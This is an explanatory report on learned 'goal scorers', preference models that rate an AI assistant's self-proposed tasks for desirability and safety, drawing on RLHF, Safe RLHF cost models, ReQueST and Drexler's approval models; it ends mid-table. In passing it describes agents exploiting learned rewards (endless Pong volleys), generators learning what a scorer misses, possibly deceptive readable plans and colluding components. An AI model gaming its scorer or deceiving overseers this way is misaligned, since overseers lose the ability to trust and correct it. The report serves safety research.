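# Learned preference models that score an AI system's candidate goals for safety

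## What is a goal scorer, and where does the idea come from?

A goal scorer is a machine-learning model that estimates how desirable or safe people would judge a goal to be, before an AI system starts to pursue it. Scorers are needed when a system can propose its own tasks, because it can produce far more proposals than anyone has time to read, and some will be useless or harmful. The scorer learns from human judgements of earlier cases, then judges new ones in place of people. The main worry about this substitution is Goodhart's law: when people select hard for high values of a measure, it stops tracking what it stood for.

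*Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a computer assistant built on a large language model. Most such assistants wait for an instruction like "schedule a meeting with John". This one monitors keyboard input, incoming mail and open web pages, and when John writes to suggest a meeting, it offers to arrange one. Human annotators marked such proposals as acceptable or not, and the researchers trained a second model to reproduce their judgments. They used the second model to grade assistants automatically. An office product could also use it to screen proposals before the assistant acts on them.

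Suppose the assistant comes up with four tasks that nobody asked for, and the second model gives each a score (the scores here are invented): offering John a slot on Thursday (0.93), reminding a client about an unpaid invoice (0.71), deleting what look like duplicate files in a shared folder (0.38), and sending the draft quarterly figures to John's team so that they can prepare (0.12). The assistant goes ahead with the first, asks the user about the second and drops the other two.

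Each of the four tasks is a *candidate goal*, meaning a goal or task that a person or an AI system has proposed and nobody has yet adopted. The model that proposes them is the *generator*. A *preference model* learns from human judgements to predict which of several options people would prefer or accept. Developers call it a *reward model* when they use its output to train another model. A *goal scorer* is a preference model that gives each candidate goal a number.

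That number can stand for two things. A *desirability score* estimates how much people would want the goal pursued. A *safety score* estimates how acceptable the goal's risks are, regardless of how useful it is. Deleting the duplicates might score high on desirability because the folder needs tidying, but low on safety because a deletion there could destroy a colleague's only copy. A scorer that uses one number for both hides this conflict. Lu and colleagues model whether the user accepts a proposal, which is closer to desirability. They also treat silence as a proposal, which succeeds when the user needs no help and fails when the user does.

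### What receives the score

Researchers who build self-directed learning agents already have a formal definition of a goal. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys agents that set their own goals ("autotelic" comes from the Greek for self and end). It defines a goal as a pair, g = (z, R), where z is a compact description of the goal and R is a function that measures progress towards it. For the shared folder, R would measure how many duplicates remain. It doesn't measure whether they should be deleted. A goal scorer adds a second function, s(z, c), which takes z and some context c and estimates human approval. The psychological definition that the survey starts from also includes a commitment to approach or avoid something. A candidate goal lacks that commitment, so it can be scored before the agent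 commits to it.

A preference model can score other things besides goals. In the meeting example, the goal is to meet with John. The plan is to read both calendars, pick Thursday at three and send an invitation. Sending the invitation is an action, its text is a finished answer, and the outcome is whatever follows, such as a colleague finding the room taken. Scoring the outcome uses the most information but happens too late to prevent anything. Scoring the goal happens first and takes little computation, but it uses the least information. "Get the client to pay the invoice" could involve a polite reminder or a threat, so a good score for the goal doesn't make every plan for reaching it acceptable. These categories can also overlap, since "send John's team the figures" is a goal and almost an action.

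A developer can use the score in two ways. The first is to select the proposals with the best scores and leave the generator unchanged. The second is to train the generator to produce more proposals that score well. If the scorer has a blind spot, selection occasionally lets a bad proposal through. Training does more damage because, over many rounds, it reinforces bad proposals that the scorer wrongly rates highly, and the generator learns to produce them.

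### Learning a reward from comparisons

The agents in the survey by Colas and colleagues rank their candidate goals by standards that concern what the agent can learn. Some methods favour goals of intermediate difficulty, some favour novel ones, and some favour those on which the agent's performance is changing fastest. None of these standards measures whether anybody wants the result. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) argues that an agent that chose what to do with no regard for people's needs or for ethics would be useless and perhaps dangerous. It proposes teaching that influences how the agent represents its goals or which ones it samples, something like an adult guiding a child's play. A learned scorer is a more mechanical way to exert the same influence.

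The mechanism comes from work on a related problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward and somebody has to write the function that gives it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to write a reward function for these tasks in terms of the robot's sensors, and a rough version tends to produce behaviour that earns reward without doing what people want. A person could give the rewards directly, but the agent needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too many for a person to watch.

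They proposed learning the reward function from a small number of human comparisons. The system shows a person two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and the person marks which is better, that they are equal, or that they can't be compared. A neural network learns a reward that fits these choices (the next section gives the formula), and the agent trains on that reward while more comparisons come in. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with the environment. With 700 comparisons, the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, although training was less stable. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, and with human feedback the agent never got past the first level of Qbert. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour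 of their time, without anyone writing a reward function for a backflip.

One side experiment by Christiano and colleagues matters more for goal scorers than their successes do. They tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training and none afterwards. On the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that had learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The learned reward had captured only part of the true reward, and the agent maximised that part. This happened because the agent's behaviour had moved away from the clips on which the reward model had trained. Careless judging was not the cause, since these tests used synthetic labels from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. A goal scorer that its developers train once and keep using while the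 generator improves is in much the same position.

Christiano and colleagues scored behaviour after it had happened, in a simulator where a failed backflip did no harm. Scoring a goal means judging it before there is any behaviour to look at.

### Drexler's models of approval

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that advanced AI could take the form of many task-focused services rather than one all-purpose agent. It proposes that such services use predictive models of human approval and disapproval as safety components. The models would assess what a system intends to do. They could rule out plans that people would plainly reject and supply sensible defaults where nobody has given an instruction.

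For training data, Drexler drew on the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that nearly everything ever written concerns "people doing things, and other people having opinions about it". News, history, novels, advice columns, court records and moral philosophy all pair actions with reactions. To fill gaps in the written cases, he added a crowd-sourced game in which participants try to "fool the AI" by inventing difficult cases where the model mispredicts whether people would approve. Those cases are then used to train it. These sources supply far more judgements than the paired clips of 2017 and cover far more of life, but nobody in them was judging an AI system's candidate goals, as the scorer must.

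The report also suggests what to do when the model is unsure. Drexler expects an imperfect model to be better at predicting whether people will care about something than whether they will approve of it. A scorer may have no good estimate of whether the user wants those duplicate files deleted, but still give a high probability that the user would want to know. The system can therefore ask a person only when predicted concern is high and approval is uncertain.

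His chapters on approval include no trained model or experiment, so they show that the idea is coherent but not that it works. He acknowledges that the criteria for approving of a self-driving car's behaviour may be simple enough, while those for a task with broad effects on human affairs may be intractable, and that people disagree about what to approve. He also notes that predicting approval of an event differs from predicting the event, so a scorer can miss consequences nobody foresaw.

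Drexler also warns that advice competing on its appeal will often be harmful, as news competing for attention is often false. He proposes that developers optimise advice for its results assuming the client accepts it, which removes any incentive to make acceptance more likely. Lu and colleagues give their proactive assistant the objective of maximising the expected rate at which users accept its proposals. This is probably harmless for meeting invitations, but for a more persuasive assistant it is close to the incentive that Drexler wanted to avoid.

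### Why separate the proposer from the judge

The 2019 report came out a month before OpenAI's first paper on its language model GPT-2, as Drexler later pointed out. He returned to the idea once such models had become capable. In his essay *The Open Agency Model*, he divides the work among three roles. Generative models produce a variety of plans in response to a prompt, a varied set of critics helps people choose among them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan in steps, under a schedule and a budget. He contrasts this with a single agent that forms its goals, plans and actions internally. The division suits large undertakings such as building a factory or developing a drug, but he thinks a single agent may do perfectly well at driving a car or playing a board game. A goal scorer would be one of the critics, working at the earliest stage.

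One argument for this separation is that it makes proposals easier to inspect. One component has to give its plan to another in a form the second can use, and people can often read that plan, record it, and reject it if it is poorly explained. Drexler holds that being able to interpret the proposals matters more than being able to interpret the processes that produced them. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* disagrees, arguing that a readable plan may still be deceptive and that the only way to be assured it isn't is to examine the model's internal activity as it produces the plan. The commenter seems right about plans from a generator that has some reason to mislead. Reading the proposal is enough to catch the more ordinary failure, in which an assistant proposes something stupid in plain English.

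The system also discards most proposals. A bad idea does no harm until something acts on it, so the generator can be inventive and fairly unreliable. If 20 proposals in 1,000 would do harm, and the scorer wrongly passes one harmful proposal in ten, two get through. Without a scorer, the developers would have to make the generator ten times safer to get the same result. This calculation assumes that the scorer's miss rate stays at one in ten whatever the generator produces. But if both models learned from the same text, they may share blind spots, and a generator trained against the scorer will produce more of what the scorer misses. Drexler asks for diverse and independent critics, but he also says that the separation is between roles, and that one large model could fill them all. An organisation that used one model for every role would lose much of the protection that independent critics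 provide.

Choosing among proposals also conveys little information about what people want. Another comment on *The Open Agency Model* points out that choosing one proposal out of four billion conveys only 32 bits (2 to the power 32 is about 4.3 billion), while the proposal itself may run to kilobytes. Doubling the number of candidates adds one bit. The commenter would rather present proposals two at a time and use each preference to generate the next pair, which would yield two billion bits from the same four billion proposals. A scorer that only chooses therefore cannot make up for a generator that has little information about what people want. Feeding preferences back to the generator would lift this limit, but it would also let the scorer's errors shape the generator, as the volleys in Pong illustrate.

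The last part of the argument is that a scorer need not pursue anything. It takes in a description and puts out a number, and developers can train it to predict human verdicts without rewarding it for what happens in the world afterwards. Drexler says that a predictive model of this kind is not itself a rational agent. The long comment under *The Open Agency Model* replies that harmless parts can still make up a harmful whole, as with misaligned corporations staffed by good people, or the overuse of common land. It adds that the parts could still collude, and that developers can also give a single agent time limits, budgets and human gatekeepers. That last point weakens the claim that open agencies are especially safe, but it doesn't weaken the case for goal scorers, since a developer could then fit one to any system that exposes its candidate goals before acting on them.

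## How does a model learn to score goals from human judgements?

To train a goal scorer, developers first collect descriptions of situations in which the assistant might propose something. These descriptions, called contexts, can include the user's open documents, recent mail and calendar. For each context, the developers collect several candidate goals, usually from the generator itself, and people judge them. The developers then fit a language model to these judgements and test it on cases they kept out of training.

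Most often, the person judging sees two candidates for the same context and picks the better one. The usual reason for using comparisons, given in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, is that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The same should hold for goals. Most people could say whether offering John a slot is a better idea than chasing an invoice, though few could write down the best thing for an assistant to do at 9:40 on a Tuesday.

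The scorer is usually an ordinary language model with its last layer replaced. A language model converts its input text into a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B, an open model), and its last layer uses that list to predict the next word. Developers replace this layer with one that multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the products to give a single score. The rest of the network is kept, so the scorer starts with what the language model had already learned about things such as invoices, shared folders and annoyed clients. Training then adjusts the new layer's weights and the rest of the network together.

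For the final test, developers count how often the scorer gives the higher score to the candidate that people preferred. The result depends heavily on which cases they held out. If they set aside random pairs, the training data will contain near-copies of many of them, and the scorer will look better than it is. Holding out all the data from certain users, or for certain kinds of goal, makes the test harder and the result more accurate. Even a respected public benchmark can mislead. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared 31 open reward models and found that as scores on the standard test, RewardBench, rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on seven newer tests did not consistently improve. Of the 20 models that led on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

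### The Bradley-Terry model and its missing zero

To fit scores to comparisons, developers need a formula that connects the two. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first candidate:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(s(a) − s(b)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose the scorer gives 2.0 to offering John a slot and 0.5 to reminding the client. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is 0.82, so the model predicts that 82% of such choices will favour the slot. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

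loss = −log σ(s(preferred) − s(rejected))

The loss is 0.20 if the person picks the slot and 1.70 if they pick the invoice. Picking the invoice makes training push the two scores towards each other about four and a half times as hard as picking the slot would push them apart.

Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 also differ by 1.5, so they give the same probability of 0.82 and the same loss. A developer can add any constant to every score without changing the fit to the data. Liu, Shi and Sun explain that comparisons identify only differences in reward, so people should interpret a learned reward only through the rankings it produces. The constant can vary between contexts, because annotators only compare candidates within the same context. A goal that scores 1.2 in one context therefore isn't necessarily better than a goal that scores 0.4 in another.

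A scorer trained only on comparisons learns which goals people prefer to others, but not whether any of them is acceptable. This matters little for a chatbot, which has to answer something, but a great deal for an assistant that chooses its own tasks, since often the right choice is none of them. If the generator proposes four goals that would each lose a client, the scorer will still put one of them at the top. More comparisons don't fix this, because even comparing every pair of goals in the world would only rank them.

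The size of the difference between two goals' scores reflects how consistently people choose one over the other, not how much the choice matters to them. If every annotator slightly prefers a tidy subject line, the loss keeps falling as the two scores move apart, so the difference keeps growing unless training penalizes large scores. If only 60% of annotators notice that one of two clean-up tasks would erase a backup and choose the other, the difference settles at about 0.4.

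### Three ways to supply a zero

The simplest remedy is to ask people to accept or reject each candidate on its own, which is how Lu and colleagues collected the data for their proactive assistant. The scorer then learns P(accept) = σ(s(g)), so a score of zero marks a goal that people accept half the time. This method loses some precision. Two annotators who rank ten goals identically may still disagree on how many to accept, with one accepting seven and the other three, and the labels don't distinguish tactless goals from catastrophic ones. A developer also has to decide whether "accept" means "I'd be happy with this" or "I wouldn't stop it", because the definition affects which goals score zero.

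A developer who wants to keep comparisons can add "do nothing" to the candidates in every context and fix its score at zero. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives P(g preferred to doing nothing) = σ(s(g) − 0) = σ(s(g)), which is the same as the accept-or-reject formula. The comparison is easier to judge consistently, though, because the annotator has a definite alternative in mind instead of a private standard of acceptability. But doing nothing isn't always harmless. If an invoice is about to pass a legal deadline, sending a rather threatening letter may be better than doing nothing, and its score will then be positive. Doing nothing is a sensible zero point for desirability but a poor one for safety, because the standard it sets drops whenever the situation gets worse, and goals that people would normally refuse then count as acceptable.

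The third remedy trains a separate model for harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) did this for chatbot answers. Its example is a user who asks how to become a serial killer. The safer answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the more helpful one is complete and well organised. An annotator with only one vote has to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, so *Safe RLHF* collected separate judgements. Annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, where safe meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

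Asking annotators about helpfulness and safety separately produced cleaner data. They agreed with one another on 69.00% of helpfulness judgements and 66.53% of safety judgements, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. When the researchers checked a tenth of the work, they approved at least 90% of the separate labels and under 80% of the combined ones.

A reward model learned the helpfulness rankings with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The harm labels went to a *cost model*, C, which scores high for harmful answers. For a pair in which y_w is the more harmful answer and y_l the less harmful one, its loss is

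−log σ(C(y_w) − C(y_l)) − log σ(s_w · C(y_w)) − log σ(s_l · C(y_l))

where s is +1 for an answer that the annotator marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The other two penalise the model when an unsafe answer scores below zero or a safe one above it.

Suppose annotators mark the goal of deleting the duplicate files as unsafe and the goal of offering John a slot as safe, and the model gives them costs of 0.8 and −1.0. The three loss terms are about 0.15, 0.37 and 0.31, which sum to 0.84 before rounding. If both costs rise by ten, the first term stays the same because the difference is still 1.8. But offering John a slot now has a cost of 9.0, well on the unsafe side, so the last term alone rises to about 9.0. The loss now includes a large penalty for a shift that comparisons could not detect.

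Dai and colleagues point out that this is still a Bradley-Terry model. Each safety label can be treated as a comparison between a real answer and a virtual answer, y_0, which lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. The virtual answer serves as a reference, as "do nothing" does, but it is better for safety because it stays at the border of what annotators call safe however bad the alternatives are.

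The cost model also learned the zero point more easily than the ranking. On held-out data from all three rounds of the project, it put 85.83% of answers on the right side of zero but ordered only 70.44% of pairs correctly. Its classification accuracy was 95.62% in the first round and fell to about 85% once the team began attacking its own chatbot to find harder prompts, which are probably closer to what a scorer would face in use. An error rate of one in seven is too high for a goal scorer to be the only check on file deletions.

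The researchers used the two models to train a chatbot for high reward, subject to a limit on cost. Over three rounds, the share of harmful answers on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Harmlessness improved much less when they replaced the cost model with a plain safe-or-unsafe classifier, so the rankings contributed something the labels alone didn't. When a classifier rates two answers as almost certainly unsafe, its scores give little indication of which is worse.

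Later work has mostly built on the cost model. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) introduces a dataset with separate helpfulness and harmlessness preferences and trains the same pair of models on it. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the same combination of rankings and safety labels but changes how the chatbot trains against them. The original method's weak point was its limit on cost. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to cost less than zero, found that impractical to enforce, and settled for a limit on the average, which a chatbot can meet while giving a few very harmful answers if the rest are safe enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticizes the method for offering no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to meet the constraint, and aims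 to provide one. Any such guarantee applies to the learned cost, so it can't correct a cost model that misjudges harm.

### Scalar scores and written rubrics

A developer could also skip the training and give a capable language model a written rubric, a list of criteria with instructions for applying them. Under a rubric for the office assistant, the model might reject any goal that destroys data without a backup or sends unpublished figures outside the team, and rate the rest from 1 to 5 for usefulness. The model reasons through the criteria in text before giving a verdict.

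Having a model reason from a written rubric has clear advantages over a scalar scorer for judging goals. The rubric sets a fixed threshold for acceptability, because "reject" is an absolute verdict. If a company changes its policy on client data, someone can edit a sentence in the rubric, whereas a scalar scorer would need new judgements and more training. A reviewer can also challenge the model's stated reasoning, though that reasoning may not be the real cause of the verdict. However, each judgement takes far more computation than producing a single number. The rubric also covers only what its author thought of, while a scalar scorer can learn patterns in human judgement that nobody has managed to write down.

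Liu and colleagues report results for chatbot answers on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to the standard test. Their scalar model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1, while the best rubric-based judge in the comparison, with 72 billion, averaged 82.1. The scalar model scored higher on safety (96.7 against 91.3) and on judging whether an answer followed precise instructions (66.2 against 54.4). The instruction-following result is surprising, because a rubric should be well suited to checking instructions one by one. The rubric-based judge scored higher on factual accuracy and on recognising ties.

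Judges that reason at length did better on questions whose answers can be worked out. On JudgeBench, a test made of difficult pairs, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini at its highest setting scored 100 on coding and 89.8 on reasoning, while the 8-billion-parameter scalar model scored 78.6 and 75.5. The scalar model did better on knowledge, scoring 76.6 to o3-mini's 67.5. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and language models have improved a lot since, so the scalar models' lead in some categories may well be gone. The split makes sense because a model that produces its score in one pass has little room to reason, for example about whether a plan to delete duplicates would also delete the only copy of something.

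The two methods also combine well. Liu and colleagues had language models write a rubric for each pair of answers, describing what a good answer to that request should contain, and used these rubrics to help people and other models label the data. The scorer was trained on the labels without being given the rubrics, so the rubrics influenced it only indirectly.

### Asking about dangers before they happen

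The scorer learns only from the candidates that people judge. A generator in ordinary use will mostly propose meetings and reminders, so a random sample of its output might contain no proposal to wipe a disk. If a scorer were trained on that sample, its score for such a proposal would be a guess. Curation therefore starts with choosing which candidates to show people.

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) trained agents to drive and navigate. Their method, ReQueST, has the user judge imaginary behaviour, so that agents don't have to behave unsafely to provide examples of unsafe behaviour. A model first learns from recordings how the environment responds to actions. ReQueST uses this model to generate sequences of events that never happened, and the user marks each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A group of neural networks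 learns to predict these labels, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied.

ReQueST generates four kinds of sequence. Some maximise the disagreement among the networks, because the user's label is then most likely to change their predictions. Some maximise the predicted reward, which exposes behaviour that the networks wrongly rate as good. Others minimise the predicted reward, to add data on unsafe states that a sensible agent would rarely reach. The rest are unlike anything the user has already labelled. Another term in the formula keeps all the sequences realistic enough for a person to understand.

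The paper illustrates the point with the trolley problem, in which a driver can divert a train so that it kills fewer people. In common situations, where one track is empty, someone who counts lives and someone who refuses ever to cause a death would give the same answer. Their answers differ only in the rare case where there are people on both tracks, so that is the case to ask about. Similarly, a scorer can learn how people weigh usefulness against safety from their judgements of the office assistant's proposal to delete the duplicates, but not from their judgements of a proposal that is both useful and safe.

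On a simple navigation task, ReQueST learned to recognise 100% of unsafe states, and the agent that used its reward model never entered one. The methods that Reddy and colleagues compared it with did not learn to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. Programs simulated the users in these tests. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) tested the approach with real people in three-dimensional environments and reported about a tenth of the unsafe behaviour that reinforcement learning typically requires. The paper assumes that people can recognise unsafe and nearly unsafe states when they see them.

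Imaginary cases are easy to produce for candidate goals. Without a simulator, a developer can ask a language model for fifty goals that an office assistant should never pursue and have them in a minute. Judging the goals is harder. Reddy and colleagues' users could see the car leaving the road, but an annotator who reads "tidy the shared folder" has to imagine what could go wrong.

### Adding reasons to preferences

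In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) ran ReQueST on a car-racing game and found it slow. Composing one 50-step sequence took over three minutes, and the most successful reward model needed 75 such sequences, so the user spent about four hours waiting. In their method, DROPJ, the user plays the game inside the learned simulator for five minutes, occasionally crashing on purpose. This supplied more varied material than ReQueST's optimiser, and the resulting agents scored somewhat higher, though the difference was only weakly significant (p = 0.06).

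DROPJ then adds a reason to each preference. The user watches two short clips and says whether each is safe, which here means staying off the grass. If exactly one is safe, it wins automatically. If both are safe, the user says which is better. The reward model learns from a label of 1 when a clip wins on safety and 0.75 when it wins for any other reason. Under the Bradley-Terry model, training on a label of 0.75 pushes the two clips' scores only about 1.1 apart, while a label of 1 pushes them as far apart as training allows, so safety outweighs speed in the finished scores.

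With 500 questions, cars trained this way spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on preferences alone. They also covered less of the track, because they slowed down for corners. The extra questions took the user about half a second per pair. In a harder version with potholes and other cars, the user named the most serious thing wrong with a clip, and each reason had its own weight. Lowering some of these weights from 1 to 0.98 changed which hazards the car took most care to avoid. With a lower weight on collisions, the car also hit more potholes, because other cars knocked it into them.

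Users give these reasons by ticking boxes, with no free text. For goals, the boxes might be permanent loss of data, disclosure of private information and mere annoyance. DROPJ also discards some of the information users give. When a user marks both clips as unsafe, the pair gets a label of 0.5, the same as two clips that are equally good. The user has made two absolute judgements, but the model learns only that the clips are equal, so the scores still have no zero point. Adding the two classification terms from Dai and colleagues' loss would recover the missing information without asking the user for anything more.

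Kazantzidis and colleagues also measured how many labelling errors DROPJ could tolerate. When they corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, its cars drove only slightly worse. Errors about pairs with an unsafe clip did far more damage. DROPJ coped when up to 10% of those answers were wrong but broke down above 15%. A project that can check only some of its labels should therefore check the ones for pairs with an unsafe clip.

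People seem to agree most about pairs that involve danger. A second person labelled the same 600 pairs. Excluding pairs that either person skipped, the two disagreed on about 2% of those that involved danger and 23% of the others. But this compares only two people, and anyone can see whether a car is on the grass. People may agree less about whether a goal such as sending draft figures to John's team is dangerous, because that depends on what is in the figures and who is on the team.

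### What careful labelling is worth

The quality of human judgements depends partly on what annotators can look up. Liu and colleagues measured this effect by improving a reward model's data in three ways. The original model averaged 71.0 across their benchmarks. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the average rose to 71.4. When they also saw notes on the type of task, the qualities to look for and how to judge that particular pair, it reached 72.1. The full procedure, which required them to use a search engine for factual claims and run the code for programming questions, raised it to 74.2. The first gain, of 0.4 points, is too small to trust because the three batches of data differed by up to 0.6 points before relabelling, but the last, of 3.2 points, is large enough to trust. If a candidate goal involved duplicate files in a shared folder, the equivalent would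 be to let the annotator open the folder and check whether the files are really duplicates. An annotator who knows the business would judge the goal better still.

Expert time is scarce, so the rest of their procedure uses the human labels to guide automatic labelling of many more pairs. Whenever the current reward model gets a human-labelled pair wrong, a search finds up to eight similar pairs in a large pool of public data, whose existing labels the team has not verified. If the model gets the pair right but with little confidence, the search finds fewer, and at 90% confidence it finds only one. Language models then relabel these pairs, using similar human-labelled examples as a guide. After eight rounds, the team had about a million pairs. It then processed tens of millions more without human help, keeping the pairs on which the trained models agreed with the existing label and having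 language models relabel many of the others.

The finished collection held 40 million pairs, of which 26 million passed curation. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model. A separate experiment on the first round compared ways of filtering. Language models working alone added 0.1 points, which may be noise, and human curation added 2.3. Showing the language models some human-labelled examples added 0.9 points compared with letting them work alone. An 8-billion-parameter model needed only 290,000 curated pairs to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

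These results are about chat, code and mathematics, so the number of points will likely differ for candidate goals. The general lesson probably carries over, because the reason for it also applies to candidate goals. Language models had already labelled much of the public data, so having another one check it adds little new information.

### When annotators disagree

Filtering by agreement treats disagreement as error. Liu and colleagues also restored many of the discarded pairs with their labels reversed, on the theory that the original labels were wrong, and this raised the scores again. That theory is sound for arithmetic questions, but people often disagree about goals because they want or know different things.

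Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analysed how a reward model learns from people with different preferences when it can't tell them apart. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a judgement but isn't in the model's input, such as who the annotator was. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot that asks users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most of its users are well off and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This is slightly more convenient for most users but does serious harm to those who needed the money.

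Suppose eight out of ten annotators think that sending the draft figures would be mildly useful, worth +1 compared with doing nothing. The other two know that the figures are confidential until Friday and value sending them at −20. The average is −3.2, so on average sending them is worse than doing nothing. But sending them wins 80% of the comparisons with doing nothing, so the scorer learns a score of about +1.4 and recommends it. The score would be exactly the same if the two had put the value at −2,000.

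The paper proves that, in general, a Bradley-Terry scorer with unlimited data ranks options by their *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all the other options. The order of two goals can therefore depend on which other candidates are shown to annotators. Suppose three annotators in five would rather send the figures than ask the user first. With only these two options, sending wins. Now suppose the pool also includes two pointless candidates, renaming the file and emailing it back to its sender. The three who favour sending rank these last, while the other two rank them above sending but below asking. Sending still wins 60% of its comparisons, but asking now wins 80%, because everyone prefers it to the pointless candidates. The scorer therefore ranks asking first, even though no annotator's preference between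 asking and sending has changed.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a scorer still ranks options correctly by average value when annotators' disagreement is random noise that affects every option alike. When people differ over particular options, the ranking can be wrong. The paper also proves that no method can always recover the average values from comparisons alone, however many it has. Annotators who understand how the scorer combines judgements also have a reason to misreport their preferences, for instance by ranking their favourite's main rival last.

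A scorer should not necessarily average everyone's values. Averaging caters to the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge could be quite dangerous. An annotator who scored every proposal at −2,000 would control the whole system. They suggest that the scorer give each option a range of possible scores instead of a single number, with a wide range where people's judgements conflict. A developer can then rank options by the low end of the range, which favours those that hardly anyone strongly dislikes.

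They tested this on a public dataset in which annotators had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. They trained scorers on each half and on both together, without labelling which half each comparison came from. They measured how often each scorer rated a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. They also measured how often it gave the higher score to the answer that people had found more helpful.

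| Training data | Type of score | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Single number | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Single number | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Single number | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Range | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Range, ranked by its low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a range of scores improved safety only when the developers ranked by the low end of the range, which roughly halved the failures seen with a single score. The scorer trained only on harmlessness was still much safer, but it judged helpfulness no better than chance. When a project knows which question each annotator was answering, training separate models, as Dai and colleagues did, looks like the better choice. A range of scores is more useful when nobody recorded the reason for a disagreement, which is most of the time with ordinary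 annotators.

The method works only if the training data keeps the raters' disagreement. Eight of the ten raters approved of sending the draft figures and two objected, which holds that goal's score at 1.4. If curators replace the split with the majority's answer, the score climbs as high as training allows, and the most contested goal in the set gets one of the highest safety scores. If they drop the case, the scorer has to extrapolate from goals that nobody objected to. Both choices remove the objections of the two raters who knew about Friday, and catching such objections was the reason for asking ten people. The usual benchmarks would barely detect the loss, because most of their questions have one preferred answer.

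Curators can remove mistakes without discarding real disagreement. Kazantzidis and colleagues tested a check in which several reward models predict the user's answer, and the program asks the user to look again if the answer is far from the prediction or the models disagree. The check caught clear slips easily, and the user still made the final decision. The Skywork team used language models to tag each pair by how controversial it was. A goal-scoring project could use such tags to send contested cases to more annotators, record every vote, and ask those in the minority what they had noticed.

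## What goal scorers have been built, and how well do they work?

The most direct example of a goal scorer is the acceptance model that Lu and colleagues trained for their proactive assistant. Other researchers have scored goals to invent games or to decide where a robot should explore. None of these scorers learned from judgements of whether a goal is safe, so good results are at most evidence that they measure desirability well.

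### Accepting and rejecting an assistant's proposals

Lu and colleagues had nine language models suggest what the assistant might do at each point in a record of computer activity. They kept five suggestions for each event. Three annotators judged each suggestion and could accept it, reject it or choose "reject all" if nothing in the record implied a task the user might want. The researchers settled each case by majority vote, which produced 1,760 labelled entries.

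The paper includes a few rejected proposals. In one, the user opens a new browser tab and the assistant offers to go through their search history and recommend searches. In another, the user switches to a code editor and does nothing, and the assistant offers to open a terminal. Such offers are irritating, and a scorer trained to reject them learns to recognize vagueness and bad timing rather than damage.

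The scorer is LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, which the team trained on 1,640 of the entries in about an hour and a half. It reads the recent events and the proposed task, writes a short thought in the first person as if it were the user, and ends with "accepted" or "rejected". It has no scoring layer like those described in the previous section, so it produces a verdict instead of a number and can't rank two proposals that it accepts. In one example, the user has been searching for remote-working software and the assistant has proposed nothing. The model writes that an interruption would disrupt the user's browsing, and accepts the lack of a proposal. Its instructions are to accept only valuable tasks and keep interruptions to a minimum; they don't cover harm or permission.

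Lu and colleagues tested the scorer on the remaining 120 entries, which fall into four types. The last two columns of the table show how often each model agreed with the majority of annotators on each type. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did the same task without the scorer's training.

| Type | Did the user need help? | What the assistant did | Correct verdict | GPT-4o | Trained scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
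| Missed need | Yes | Stayed silent | Reject | 3.33% | 80.00% |
| Non-response | No | Stayed silent | Accept | 100% | 86.67% |
| Correct detection | Yes | Proposed a task the user wanted | Accept | 100% | 100% |
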